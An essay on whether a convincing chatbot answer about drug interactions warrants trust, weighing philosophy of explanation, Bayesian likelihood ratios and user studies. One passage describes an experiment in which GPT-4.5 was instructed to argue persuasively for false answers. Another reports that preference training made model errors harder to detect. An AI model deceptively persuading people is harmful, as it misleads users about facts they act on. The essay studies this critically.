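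Fluent continuation can also be right much of the time. Floridi and colleagues imagine someone asking why a car won't start on a cold morning. A model that repeats the most common explanation, a weak battery, will often be right because weak batteries are often the cause. Similarly, if most of the pairs people ask about are safe, a model that writes the usual reassuring page will usually be right but will fail on the dangerous pairs. Floridi and colleagues use "over-abduction" for a model's habit of offering an explanation when a careful person would say she needs more information.

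Competent people often settle on an answer before working out an argument for it, and this need not be dishonest. A pharmacist may remember that two drugs are safe together and work out an explanation about enzymes only when a customer asks why. Her answer is as reliable as her memory, however good the explanation is. A reader who found out that a model had done the same would learn nothing about its reliability, but she could no longer assume that the model reached its answer through the argument it gave.

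The reader can try two of these tests without knowing any pharmacology. She could invent a drug name and ask whether it's safe with one of her medicines. She could also ask about her real pair in two new conversations, saying in one that she hopes to take both tonight and in the other that she would rather avoid the second drug. If the model writes confidently about the invented drug, or its answer changes with her hopes, she has good reason to distrust its first answer. Good results would be weaker evidence in its favour, because a model might recognise a false drug name and still be wrong about how two real drugs interact.

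Two processes in the table can be reliable without any reasoning about the drugs: recall, and an answer fixed by recall and argued for afterwards. But the reader is inclined to believe the more specific claim that the model reasoned its way reliably to the answer. Van Fraassen pointed out that when one theory extends another, the longer one can be false in more ways. According to the encyclopedia, it is doubtful that his point holds for theories in general, but it clearly applies here, because "a reliable process that reasoned" can't be more probable than "a reliable process". Only reliability bears on whether the reader should trust the answer.

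### A machine with every answer stored

Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) presents a famous extreme case of recall. It defends psychologism, the view that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the kind of information processing that produces it. On this view, two systems could behave exactly alike in every actual or possible situation, yet process information so differently that only one of them is intelligent.

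Block imagined a machine that holds a conversation by looking up every reply. Its programmers write one sensible response to each possible opening sentence, then one to each thing the person could say next, and so on up to a fixed length of conversation. The machine finds the conversation so far in its table and prints the stored reply. It would seem as intelligent as its programmers to anyone talking to it, but Block concluded that it has no intelligence of its own. If he is right, no amount of sensible conversation can prove that a system reasons.

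No one could build this machine. Someone who talks at 200 words a minute, with five characters to a word and about one bit of information to a character, produces about 1,000 bits a minute. That allows $2^{1000}$, or roughly $10^{301}$, different minutes of talk, while the observable universe contains about $10^{80}$ atoms. On assumptions like these, Stuart Shieber estimated that even a table the size of the universe could only cover conversations shorter than a minute. Block accepted that the machine was impossible in practice, but he was arguing about what intelligence is, so he needed the machine only to be conceivable.

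McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, does not accept his verdict even on the imaginary machine, and argues that we must properly explain where the table came from. If a programmer had started with a working computer model of a mind and automatically transformed it into a table, the table would be an optimised version of that model. McDermott concludes that anyone who would credit the original model with mental states should credit the table with them too, so we can't dismiss out of hand the possibility that the table is intelligent.

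The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* distinguishes the claim that good conversation is evidence of thinking from the claim that it logically guarantees thinking. Block's lookup machine is a counterexample to the second claim. It gives us very little reason to doubt the first, because the machine is physically impossible and we will never meet one.

The reader can't easily rule out that the model had stored the answer to her question. A table of every possible conversation wouldn't fit in the universe, so a model couldn't discuss any subject at length by looking up whole conversations. But a table of drug interactions is small. Two thousand drugs make just under two million pairs, and a phone could easily store a yes or no for each. A model could have learned the answers to a great many questions like hers.

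### The case against reasoning

In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) describe a debate between people who credit these systems with human-like abilities and people who attribute their success to shallow pattern matching. Floridi and colleagues are among the sceptics. They say that when a model answers that Neil Armstrong was the first person on the Moon, it is giving the most likely continuation of the question, without consulting a store of facts or thinking about the Moon landing.

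One objection is that models sometimes do better than people on reasoning tests, including abstract analogies. Floridi and colleagues reply that a student who has seen enough worked examples can solve another problem in the same format without understanding it, and will fail when the problem has a twist. The opposite objection is that models have no common sense or grasp of causes, so their explanations can resemble human abduction only in the wording. Floridi and colleagues agree that a person who sees smoke infers a real fire, while a model produces the word "fire" because the two words often appear together as effect and cause. But they argue that such associations are often enough to imitate causal reasoning, since models answer many questions about causes successfully. They also deny that hidden reasoning text makes a difference in kind, because the model writes it one token at a time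 like everything else.

They accept, however, that larger models trained on more text give better explanations, which are becoming harder to distinguish from human ones. They still think the models imitate rather than reason, so they say a reader should treat a model's explanation more like an anonymous forum post than an expert's opinion. That is sensible advice for someone who knows nothing about the model's past accuracy, but it doesn't follow from the claim that the model can't reason. A pharmacist who has found 95 per cent of the model's answers to similar questions correct should trust it much more than an anonymous poster, whether or not it reasons.

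Højer (2025), in *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, makes the sceptical case more precise. Højer describes a model as a Markov kernel, a function that takes a stretch of text and returns a probability for each possible next token. If the model were logical, these probabilities should barely move when someone rewords the text without changing its logic:

$$V\big(\kappa(\cdot \mid x),\ \kappa(\cdot \mid t(x))\big) \le \epsilon$$

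Here x is the original text, t(x) is the reworded text, and κ gives the model's probabilities for the next token after each. V measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are, and ε is a small number. Højer adds that when a statement follows from the text by a valid rule, the probability that the model continues with that statement should be close to 1. Training rewards the model for matching the text it learned from and enforces neither condition, so any logical consistency comes from regularities in that text.

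The reader could try a rough version of Højer's first condition by asking about her two drugs in the opposite order. If the answer changes, something is wrong. But the chatbot that always answers yes would pass this test, and Højer acknowledges that such measures would show only how stable the model's predictions are. People would fail a strict version because the wording of a question often affects their judgments, yet nobody concludes that people never reason.

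### The case for reasoning

Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, argue that ChatGPT is a full linguistic and cognitive agent, with beliefs, desires and plans. They accuse many sceptics of a fallacy they call "just an X", which here means showing that a model predicts text and concluding that it only predicts text. A hundred-dollar bill, for example, is dyed cotton and linen, but it is also worth a hundred dollars. The sceptic could add that text prediction explains everything the system does. They reply that nobody has shown this, and that a sceptic who leaves understanding and answering questions out of "everything" has assumed the conclusion.

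This is a good reply to the sceptic who relies only on how the program works, but it doesn't show that a model reasons. Cappelen and Dever argue for that separately. They start from simple observations, such as that ChatGPT understands a question about the capital of France and answers it correctly. They then argue that anything that answers questions performs actions, anything that performs actions has intentions, and anything that has intentions has goals. They also hold that anything that can choose actions to reach its goals, and answers to fit questions, can reason.

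Many sceptics would reject the first step, because they dispute that the chatbot "understands the question". Cappelen and Dever respond that we also find out about other people's minds by talking to them, without examining their neurons. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) agrees with an earlier critic that people's judgments about chatbots reflect anthropomorphising assumptions. If so, what seems obvious to someone using a chatbot may come from habits formed in dealing with people.

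Even if Cappelen and Dever's whole argument succeeds, it won't show the reader that a reliable process produced the answer. One step in the argument is that anything that reliably and correctly answers questions on a topic knows things about that topic. That step starts from reliability, which is what the reader is trying to establish. Cappelen and Dever also argue that poor performance is no evidence against having a mind, since children and adults plainly have minds and make all sorts of mistakes. By the same reasoning, having a mind doesn't guarantee good performance, so ChatGPT could be a thinking agent and still be bad at pharmacology.

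### Evidence from inside the models

Cappelen and Dever believe that the answers to their questions don't depend on the details of a model's inner workings. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, instead look for structures inside models that perform some of the functions of understanding. They reject the view that a language model is a rough version of Block's machine that relies only on superficial word statistics.

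One example is Othello-GPT, a small model that researchers trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. One move can flip many discs at once, so the list doesn't directly show what is on the board. The researchers excluded from training every game that began with a particular opening, about a quarter of all possible games, and the model still predicted legal moves in them. They could also read the position of the discs from the model's internal activity, with error rates as low as 1.7 per cent. When they altered this internal record of the board, the model chose moves that were legal only in the altered position.

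Another small model learned modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as they do on a clock. With a limit of 113, for instance, 55 plus 71 gives 13. At first the model memorised the sums it had seen and did badly on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the training examples, it began to get nearly all the new sums right. When researchers examined its internal workings, they found that it had learned to treat the numbers as rotations around a circle and add the angles, and no longer relied on a stored table.

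Beckmann and Queloz are careful not to extend these results too far. Othello is a closed game with 64 squares, and even there the model seemed to use simpler shortcuts near the end. They describe large models as a "motley mix" of mechanisms, from verbatim memory to general principles, running in parallel. When Claude 3.5 completes "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", one pathway promotes sports in general and another promotes basketball in particular. The processes in the table could overlap in the same way, so it may be impossible to tell which of them produced the reader's page.

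A sound reasoning mechanism doesn't always determine a model's answer. Researchers found a circuit in one model that handled the logic of syllogisms correctly, but other circuits that responded to the content could override it. The model was less likely to accept a valid argument about apples being "vegetations" and vegetations being "institutions" than one with the same form about apples being fruit. If something similar happens with arguments about drugs, a model could accept a valid argument for a familiar conclusion but reject one for a surprising warning.

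Beckmann and Queloz conclude from this that even broad success in a model's answers can't show whether it relies on unifying principles or on many shallow shortcuts. They think this undermines the basis for trusting it. That seems too strong if trust only requires reliability on a defined kind of question, because a model that uses shortcuts but gets 95 per cent of common drug pairs right is reliable about common drug pairs. Their case is better for unfamiliar questions, because knowing that a model uses a general principle gives some reason to expect it to handle a new case, and knowing that it uses shortcuts doesn't.

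Researchers can detect some of these differences by changing the model itself. In one study that Beckmann and Queloz describe, removing the weights that mattered only for particular inputs suppressed the model's ability to recite text verbatim and answer factual questions from memory, but left its ability to reason logically and answer questions about a supplied text largely intact. Memory and more general abilities therefore seem to depend on partly different components. A user can't run such an experiment on a commercial chatbot, and researchers would still have to work out which components had contributed to a particular answer.

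### Are the successes just familiar patterns?

Floridi and colleagues argue that when a model occasionally outperforms people, this is often a sign that it has fitted common patterns too closely. They cite, among other evidence, models that solved a problem but failed when researchers changed it slightly. The models they name include GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now several generations old, so their failures are weak evidence about what current models can do.

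The Othello and addition experiments show that at least some models do more than repeat answers they have seen. The researchers knew exactly what was in the training data and tested the models on cases outside it. Outsiders can't do this with commercial chatbots because they don't know everything the models learned from. The nearest substitute is to test the chatbot on a problem with no published solution. If it solves the problem, it can't have recalled the solution unless the solution leaked into the training text, but it could still have adapted a similar problem's solution.

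In 2026, Yang and Wang gave language models impossible mechanics problems. A model that only matched each problem to the nearest ordinary one would probably calculate an answer. Recent models instead rejected the problem in most of their replies, which is hard to explain as recall of a standard solution. A sceptic could respond that textbooks and forums contain many trick questions, so "this can't be done" is also a familiar pattern.

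That response is possible, but it makes the idea of a "pattern" much broader. If combining known methods to deal with a new problem counts as pattern matching, then most students and pharmacists are pattern matchers too, and the term no longer distinguishes models from people who reason. The sceptic needs a version of the claim that some result could contradict. Højer's conditions come close to one, because researchers can measure how much a model's answers change when the logic of a question stays the same.

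The reader's equivalent of an unpublished problem would be a question about a drug so new that nobody had written about its interactions. If her medicines are common, people have probably written about them together many times. Even a correct answer would then be poor evidence that the model had reasoned, because recall would explain it just as well.

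## How much being convinced should raise confidence

Several of the processes that could have written a convincing page are unreliable. If a reader could estimate how often reliable and unreliable processes write pages that convince her, she could work out how much being convinced by a page should change her confidence that a reliable process wrote it.

### Bayes' theorem in odds

Let R be the hypothesis that a reliable process wrote the page, and let C be the fact that the page convinces her. Her prior, P(R), is the probability she gave to R before reading. Her posterior, P(R | C), is the probability she should give it afterwards. Bayes' theorem connects the two:

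$$P(R \mid C) = \frac{P(C \mid R)\,P(R)}{P(C)}$$

An equation of the same form holds for ¬R, the hypothesis that the process is unreliable. Dividing the first equation by the second removes P(C) and leaves the odds form of the theorem:

$$\frac{P(R \mid C)}{P(\neg R \mid C)} = \frac{P(R)}{P(\neg R)} \times \frac{P(C \mid R)}{P(C \mid \neg R)}$$

The last fraction, the likelihood ratio, is the probability of a convincing page if the process is reliable divided by the probability of one if the process is unreliable. She multiplies her prior odds by this ratio to get her new odds.

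Two hypothetical readers each start out 70% sure that their source is reliable, which is odds of 7 to 3. The first reader's sources write convincingly 90% of the time if they are reliable and 10% of the time if they aren't. Her likelihood ratio is 9, so a convincing output raises her odds to 21 to 1, or about 95%. The second reader's sources write convincingly 95% of the time if they are reliable and 90% of the time if they aren't. Her ratio is about 1.06, so a convincing output leaves her about 71% sure.

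Suppose 700 of 1,000 sources are reliable. For the first reader, 630 of the reliable sources and 30 of the unreliable ones produce a convincing text, so 630 of the 660 convincing texts come from reliable sources. For the second reader, 665 of the reliable sources and 270 of the unreliable ones produce a convincing text, so more than a quarter of the 935 convincing texts come from unreliable sources.

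The second reader may still reasonably trust her source, since 71% is well above half. But nearly all of that confidence comes from her prior. If she had started at 30%, she would have finished at 31%, while the first reader would have gone from 30% to 79%. The prior has to come from something other than the output, such as published test results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that probability theory can only give us new probabilities once we already have some.

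Reliable sources nearly always write convincingly in both worlds, so the difference comes from how often unreliable sources do too. This is also roughly why Peirce wanted abduction to start from a surprising fact. The reader who compared a reliable process only with random words was treating the chance of an unreliable source writing convincingly as almost zero.

### What acceptance was worth in one experiment

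*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) reports the figures needed to estimate such a ratio. The researchers gave high school graduates eight maths, physics and chemistry problems each from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants knew enough to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem. An AI system had answered four of the problems correctly and four incorrectly. The participants said whether they thought each answer was correct, and lost 25 cents of their bonus for each misjudgment.

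Palod and colleagues assigned 25 people to each of five conditions. The first group saw only the answer. The second also saw an explanation written afterwards to justify the answer. The third saw a summary of the model's reasoning trace, the fourth saw the trace itself, and the fifth saw arguments for and against the answer. The last column of the table is calculated from the other two and does not appear in the paper.

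| What participants saw | Accepted correct answers | Accepted wrong answers | Likelihood ratio of acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 60.4% | 54.2% | 1.1 |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 1.3 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 1.3 |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 1.4 |
| Arguments on both sides | 67.7% | 46.9% | 1.4 |

Many studies report only overall accuracy and recall, the share of correct answers that people accepted. When half of the answers are wrong, these two figures are enough to calculate the ratio, because accuracy is then the average of recall and the share of wrong answers that people rejected. For the trace, recall of 75.0% and accuracy of 60.4% imply that people accepted about 54% of the wrong answers, which agrees with the table.

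All five ratios are much closer to 1 than to 9. Half of the AI's answers were right. Among the answers participants accepted, 58% were right when they had read the trace, compared with 53% when they had seen only the answer. Rejection was more informative. People who read the trace rejected 46% of the wrong answers and 25% of the right ones, so the answers they rejected were right only about 35% of the time.

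The paper's abstract describes reasoning traces and after-the-fact explanations as "persuasive but not informative", and claims that they increase acceptance whether or not the answer is correct. The table doesn't support this claim for the trace. Compared with showing the answer alone, adding the trace raised acceptance of correct answers by almost 15 points and didn't change acceptance of wrong ones. The summary raised acceptance of correct answers and slightly lowered acceptance of wrong ones. The one-sided explanation fits the abstract better because it raised both, though by about 14 points for correct answers and only 4 for wrong ones.

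False trust, the share of accepted answers that were wrong, was highest among people who saw only the answer, at 47.3%, compared with 41.9% among those who saw the trace. These figures contradict the introduction, which also claims that traces and explanations significantly increased false trust compared with the answer alone.

The significance tests compare each of the other conditions with the arguments on both sides, so they don't settle the abstract's claim, which needs a comparison with the answer alone. Two of the twelve tests on accuracy and acceptance were significant. Compared with people who saw the arguments on both sides, people who saw only the answer judged less accurately, and people who saw the one-sided explanation accepted more wrong answers. The trace and the arguments on both sides did not differ significantly on any of these measures, and people judged equally accurately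 with either.

The trace would be better described as weakly informative. When people see it, the 95% confidence interval for their accuracy runs from 53.6% to 67.0%, which excludes the 50% expected from guessing, while the interval for the answer alone includes it. This conclusion is tentative because the intervals treat each person's eight judgments as if they came from eight different people. Palod and colleagues are right to worry about the trace, since people who see it still accept more than half of the wrong answers.

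The reader with the two medicines most resembles the participants who said they didn't know how to solve a problem, and her page most resembles the one-sided explanation. Such participants were 51.2% accurate with that explanation, no better than tossing a coin, and 58.9% accurate with the trace.

Palod and colleagues also asked participants whether the AI's reasoning had helped them understand how the model reached its answer. When people said the trace had helped, their figures give a ratio of only about 1.06, because they accepted 89% of the correct answers and 84% of the wrong ones. When people said it hadn't helped, the ratio was about 2.3. So people who felt they understood the trace were worse at telling whether its answer was right. This could be a fluke, since the groups are small and the one-sided explanation didn't show the same pattern, but it is a reason for caution about treating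 a sense of understanding as evidence.

The fact-checking experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) had more favourable results. People found explanations useful for seeing where an AI system might be less reliable, although they cared most about the evidence behind the output. But people can find an explanation useful without judging better because of it. In the exam experiment, participants rated the one-sided explanation as helpful more often than any other kind, and it also led them to accept the most wrong answers.

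### From one answer to the process behind it

The ratios in the table concern whether an answer is correct. A reader's reaction to one page is even weaker evidence that the process behind the answer is reliable, because a reliable process sometimes gets a question wrong and an unreliable one often gets it right.

Suppose that a reliable process is right 95% of the time and an unreliable one 50% of the time. Suppose also that whether the page convinces her depends only on whether the answer is correct, at the rates for the reasoning trace. She would then accept 75% of a process's correct answers and 54% of its wrong ones, so the likelihood ratio for reliability is:

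$$\frac{P(C \mid R)}{P(C \mid \neg R)} = \frac{0.95 \times 0.75 + 0.05 \times 0.54}{0.50 \times 0.75 + 0.50 \times 0.54} = \frac{0.7395}{0.645} \approx 1.15$$

The ratio of 1.39 for the answer becomes 1.15 for the process. If she was 70% sure that the process was reliable, she should now be about 73% sure. On these assumptions, her confidence in the answer should rise a little more, from 81.5% before she read it to about 86%. Most people would want a higher chance than that of the answer being right before taking two drugs that might interact dangerously.

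Most of the dilution would remain even if she had perfect judgment. If she accepted every correct answer and no wrong ones, the ratio for an accepted answer would be 0.95 divided by 0.50, or 1.9, and her confidence in the process would rise from 70% to about 82%. If she knew that the answer was wrong, the ratio would be 0.05 divided by 0.50, or 0.1, and her confidence would fall from 70% to about 19%. One certain error would therefore lower her confidence in this process much more than one certain success would raise it.

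The calculation assumes that reliability affects persuasion only through correctness. The ratio would be higher if reliable processes also produced better explanations, even for wrong answers. It would be lower if someone had built an unreliable process specifically to persuade. It could then fall below 1, and being convinced should make her less confident.

For *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) instructed OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to argue for whichever answer they assigned it and allowed it to make false claims. Each of 123 undergraduates had five short conversations with it about questions in science, logic and probability. In the last conversation, it always argued against the student's original answer. Students switched to its answer 82% of the time when it argued for a false answer and 76% of the time when it argued for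 a true one.

Those figures give a ratio of about 0.93, but the difference was not statistically significant, so they are also consistent with a ratio of 1. In the students' first conversations, before they had any experience of the assistant, the model succeeded more often when arguing for the truth (81%) than when arguing for a falsehood (61%). That gives a ratio of about 1.3, but this difference wasn't significant either. The last conversation was also about a question the student had felt especially unsure about, which probably made it easier to change her mind in either direction. The experiment shows how well people can resist a model that is trying to mislead them, which is a different problem from spotting a model's unintended mistakes.

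Several weak pieces of evidence can together justify a larger increase in confidence than one piece can, if they are independent. If ten pages on different drug questions all convinced the reader, and each multiplied her odds by 1.15, she would go from 70% to about 90%. Her ten reactions wouldn't be independent if they shared a cause, such as her own readiness to believe confident prose. She would also need to know that the ratio really is 1.15 for her and this chatbot.

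Jones and colleagues found that people learned little from repeated conversations unless someone told them the right answers. Without that feedback, an assistant that had always been wrong persuaded them 48% of the time, compared with 38% for one that had always been right. With feedback, the assistant that had always been wrong persuaded them 21% of the time, and the one that had always been right 67%. Reading ten convincing but unchecked pages about drugs is like having the conversations without feedback.

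### More accurate models, but no easier to check

The ratios so far come from particular readers and models, and they might improve as models do. In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested whether more accurate models also write justifications that make their errors easier to notice, a quality they call error verifiability.

Simply counting how often people judge answers correctly won't measure it. If a model is right 90% of the time, someone who accepts everything without reading a word of justification will also be right 90% of the time. Zhu and colleagues therefore first have a rater, who may be a person or another language model, judge each answer on its own. They then sort the answers into four groups: wrong answers that the rater accepted, wrong answers that the rater caught, right answers that the rater rejected, and right answers that the rater accepted.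 For each group, they measure how often a rater who also sees the justification reaches the correct verdict, and they average the four results:

$$v_{\text{bal}} = \frac{v_1 + v_2 + v_3 + v_4}{4}$$

The subscripts number the four groups in the order above. A rater who accepts every answer scores 0.5, the same as one who guesses, because she judges only the two groups of correct answers correctly. A score of 1 means that raters who saw the justifications always reached the correct verdict.

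Balanced verifiability is similar to the likelihood ratio but not identical to it. Leaving aside the first round of judgments, suppose that one set of explanations leads people to accept 90% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones, while another leads them to accept 60% and 10%. Both give an average score of 0.75. But the likelihood ratio for acceptance is 2.25 in the first case and 6 in the second, so someone who has accepted an answer should be much more confident that it is right in the second case.

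Zhu and colleagues ran a study with 19 undergraduates and 40 competition maths problems. Each student judged eight answers with a justification and eight without. They were right 83.6% of the time when they saw only the answer and 80.9% when they also saw the justification. The difference is about four judgments out of 152, which is very weak evidence that the justifications did harm, but they don't seem to have helped much. These students had passed a maths placement test and could often check an answer for themselves.

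The language models that acted as raters benefited much more. When they had to reply immediately, their accuracy rose from 55.0% with the answer alone to 84.8% with the justification. Zhu and colleagues conclude that justifications help most when they supply information the rater wouldn't otherwise have. The reader with no pharmacology lacks information, but she can't check what the page supplies. A rater can look for mistakes in a calculation by following the steps, but a page about enzymes makes separate factual claims that each need checking against another source.

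For the main experiments, Zhu and colleagues used only language models as raters. These agreed moderately well with the students, scoring about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers followed two small open models through successive stages of training. Accuracy rose sharply, by as much as 56 percentage points on a set of school arithmetic problems, but verifiability hardly changed. In one model, a stage of training on people's preferences made wrong answers harder to catch. Raters who had at first accepted a wrong answer to an arithmetic problem changed their minds on seeing the justification 71.7% of the time before that stage and 60.2% of the time after it.

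In a comparison of seven models, the most accurate similarly tended to have some of the lowest verifiability scores, mainly because raters missed more of their wrong answers. Better models may write more deceptive explanations, or their mistakes may be harder to see because they fail mostly on hard questions, whereas weak models also make mistakes on easy questions, which are usually easy to see. Sorting the answers by the first round of judgments corrects for some of this difference in difficulty, but probably not all of it. Zhu and colleagues suggest that future studies should show raters identical justifications from different models, which would help to separate the two effects.

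A more accurate model can leave a reader much better off even if she is no better at judging its answers. If a model is right 90% of the time on questions like hers, and she is 1.3 times as likely to be convinced by a right answer as by a wrong one, she should be about 92% sure of a convincing answer. The model's accuracy accounts for 90 of those points and her own judgment for the other 2, so she would learn more from finding out the model's accuracy than from reading the answer closely.

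Changing how the justifications were written had small and inconsistent effects. Numbered steps, simpler language and a more professional tone all lowered the scores on the arithmetic problems. For factual questions, the researchers had a stronger model check each claim and mark the ones it couldn't confirm. This raised verifiability in every case, by 0.03 to 0.09. The annotations added information missing from the original explanations.

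### Confidence without better judgment

Readers can also become more confident without becoming better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, showed people answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. Most participants had no special knowledge of the subjects. On the multiple-choice questions, participants generally overestimated the models' accuracy.

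Steyvers and colleagues measured how well people told right answers from wrong ones by calculating the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer received a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. On this measure, 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. People scored between 0.59 and 0.60 for the three models, while the models' own internal probabilities scored between 0.75 and 0.78 on the same questions. The internal probabilities therefore contained some information about which answers were doubtful, which the models' explanations mostly did not convey.

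In a second experiment, the researchers varied the length of the explanations. Some responses said only how sure the model was of its answer, in about nine words, while the longest were typically between 64 and 115 words, depending on the model. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones, with scores of 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for the nine-word responses. If the page about the medicines convinces the reader partly because its explanation is long, she has reason to be somewhat less confident.

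These models are several generations old, and today's models probably make different mistakes. But the effect of length depends mainly on readers, and there's no obvious reason it would have disappeared.

Steyvers and colleagues thought better wording could help. When they selected only the cases in which the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence, with low-probability answers worded as "I am not sure", people's ratings tracked correctness better. Zhu and colleagues rewrote a model's least confident answers to sound uncertain and got almost no improvement. The difference may come partly from the questions. Hedging can only help if the model's confidence is low when it is wrong, and Steyvers and colleagues chose questions that covered a wide range of model confidence, which gave them plenty of doubtful answers to flag. Zhu and colleagues drew theirs at random.

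### Does a lovely explanation deserve extra credit?

None of the formulas above has a term for explanation. Someone who updates beliefs by Bayes' theorem (a Bayesian) needs only priors and likelihoods. Defenders of inference to the best explanation, whom Peter Lipton called explanationists, think the quality of an explanation should also affect what we believe.

Lipton distinguishes lovely explanations, which would provide a lot of understanding if they were true, from likely ones, which are probably true. A conspiracy theory can be lovely, because it would make sense of many puzzling events at once, and still be very unlikely. If "best" in "inference to the best explanation" meant likeliest, the rule would be trivial, because a reader following it would just believe whatever she already had most reason to think true. To get any guidance from the rule, she has to start by judging how lovely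 an explanation is, so its defenders have to show that lovely explanations are usually likely too.

The reader has two easily confused explanations to assess. The account of the enzymes explains why the drugs would be safe together. The hypothesis that a reliable process wrote the page explains why she is seeing such an account. The account could be very lovely without making the hypothesis more likely, because an unreliable model can also write a lovely account. The page's loveliness therefore affects her view of the process only through the likelihood ratio.

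According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lipton argued in 2004 that a Bayesian should also be an explanationist. Bayes' theorem doesn't determine which priors to start with, so he proposed using explanatory considerations to set them, and to set the likelihoods where these aren't already fixed. It is hard to say how explanatory considerations should do this. Giving the best explanation a higher prior than its rivals doesn't clearly set the explanationist apart, because a Bayesian who thinks explanation is irrelevant might happen to give it an even higher prior.

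Other explanationists go further and would give the hypothesis that best explains the new evidence more probability than Bayes' theorem allows. Igor Douven and Jonah Schupbach found that people tend to do something like this, and Douven reported that the participants who gave more weight to explanation were also more accurate.

Van Fraassen objected that such a rule is either redundant, because it agrees with Bayes' theorem, or irrational, because it leaves anyone who follows it open to a set of bets that together guarantee a loss. Suppose that the second reader from the start of this section plans to be 80% sure after a convincing page, when Bayes' theorem allows only 71%. Before reading, she sells a bookmaker a ticket for $71, which is a fair price by her own probabilities. The ticket pays $100 if the process is reliable, and the sale is cancelled if the page is unconvincing. If the page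 convinces her, the ticket is then worth $80 to her, and she buys it back at a loss of $9. To profit even if the page is unconvincing, the bookmaker also offers her a fair bet that it will be convincing. She loses her stake if it isn't and wins less than $9 if it is, so she ends up poorer in both cases.

Patrick Maher and Brian Skyrms replied that a loss may be worth accepting for a gain elsewhere. Douven has argued that some rules that reward explanation can reach a high probability for the true hypothesis faster on average than Bayes' theorem does, and a scientist might care more about that than about losing money to a hypothetical bookmaker. He also argued in 1999 that it makes no sense to call a rule for changing beliefs incoherent on its own, because people lose money through a combination of their beliefs and the bets they accept. He described a coherent combination of betting rules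 and a belief rule that rewards explanation. For instance, the reader in the example could refuse to sell a ticket for $71 if she already expects to value it at $80 after reading.

These are reasonable replies, and the guaranteed loss doesn't seem to be a decisive objection. But the replies don't help the reader when the likelihood ratio is close to 1. If explanation only sets her prior, as Lipton proposed, then her 70% already includes any support the idea of a reliable process deserves for being simple and satisfying, and a convincing page doesn't entitle her to count that support again.

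Giving a bonus for every convincing page could make a reader confident in an unreliable source. Suppose that the second reader's source is unreliable and 10% of its pages fail to convince her, where a reliable source would fail only 5% of the time. Each failure should halve her odds that the source is reliable, and each convincing page should multiply them by about 1.06. After 100 typical pages, 90 of them convincing, a Bayesian who started at 70% would be about 23% sure that the source was reliable. Now suppose that she adds a small explanatory bonus and multiplies her odds by 1.1 for each convincing page. After the same 100 pages, she would be about 92% sure that the unreliable source was reliable.

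Douven could answer that only an explanation that is better than its rivals should get a bonus. Here an unreliable source would explain a convincing page almost as well as a reliable one, so neither deserves much of a bonus. But then his rule and Bayes' theorem lead to nearly the same result, and she should stay close to 70% until she has evidence that an unreliable source would be less likely than a reliable one to produce.

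## Why the inference works for people and weakens when text is cheap

When a pharmacist tells a customer that she can take two medicines together, she usually believes him without checking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several philosophers, including Harman (1965), Adler (1994), Fricker (1994) and Lipton (1998), who have argued that trust in what other people say rests on inference to the best explanation. In Jonathan Adler's version, the best explanation of why someone says something is normally that he believes it "for duly responsible reasons" and wants his listener to believe it too. If his reasons are good, what he says is probably true. People make this inference so often that the customer may not notice she is making it.

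Adler says "normally" because other explanations are possible. The pharmacist could be lying, guessing or repeating a rumour. The customer can mostly ignore these possibilities because people who give fluent, detailed advice about drugs have usually studied them. Inventing a detailed account, with references, and keeping it consistent also takes effort, often more than the pharmacist would need to repeat what he knows. He is also accountable for his mistakes and could lose his licence over a dangerous one.

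Little of this applies to the page about the two medicines. A language model can write like an expert on nearly any subject, including subjects on which it is often wrong. It uses about as many tokens to invent a reference as to give a real one, and inventing one takes less work if finding the real one requires a search. The model has no licence to lose. The company that sells it has a reputation to protect, and so a reason to reduce errors overall, but nobody there has read this answer and vouched for it.

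Expert prose from a language model is still some evidence of expertise. The text from which the model learned how pharmacists write also contained a lot of what pharmacists know, so a model that writes well about drugs probably has more correct information about them than a program that can't write a paragraph. Good prose therefore helps a reader tell a modern chatbot from one of ten years ago, but it doesn't help them tell which of the modern chatbot's answers are right.

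She might argue that she is trusting the people who wrote the model's training text, since they mostly had reasons for what they wrote. This works if the page accurately repeats something a competent person wrote. But a model can also combine pieces of many texts into a claim that no one made, so no author's reasoning explains it. If the references on the page are genuine, she can open one and go back to trusting a human author.

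### When a signal is worth believing

Economists have studied how a receiver can rely on a message when the sender might gain by faking it. The best-known model is Michael Spence's from 1973, which *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) applies to written job applications. In the model, an employer can't see how able an applicant is, but able applicants can produce some visible signal more easily than weak ones can.

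Suppose that writing a letter tailored to the job raises an applicant's expected earnings by $100. An able programmer quickly understands what the job involves, so the letter costs her $40 worth of time. A weak programmer would have to puzzle over the job for much longer, at a cost of $160. The able programmer comes out $60 ahead by writing the letter. The weak one would lose $60, so he doesn't write it. Employers who assume that tailored letters come from able programmers turn out to be right, and they go on rewarding them. The signal separates the two kinds of applicant as long as

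$$c_{\text{able}} < b < c_{\text{weak}}$$

where b is the benefit of sending the letter and the two c's are what it costs each applicant. The letter needn't contain any useful facts about the applicant. It informs the employer because only one kind of applicant finds it worth writing.

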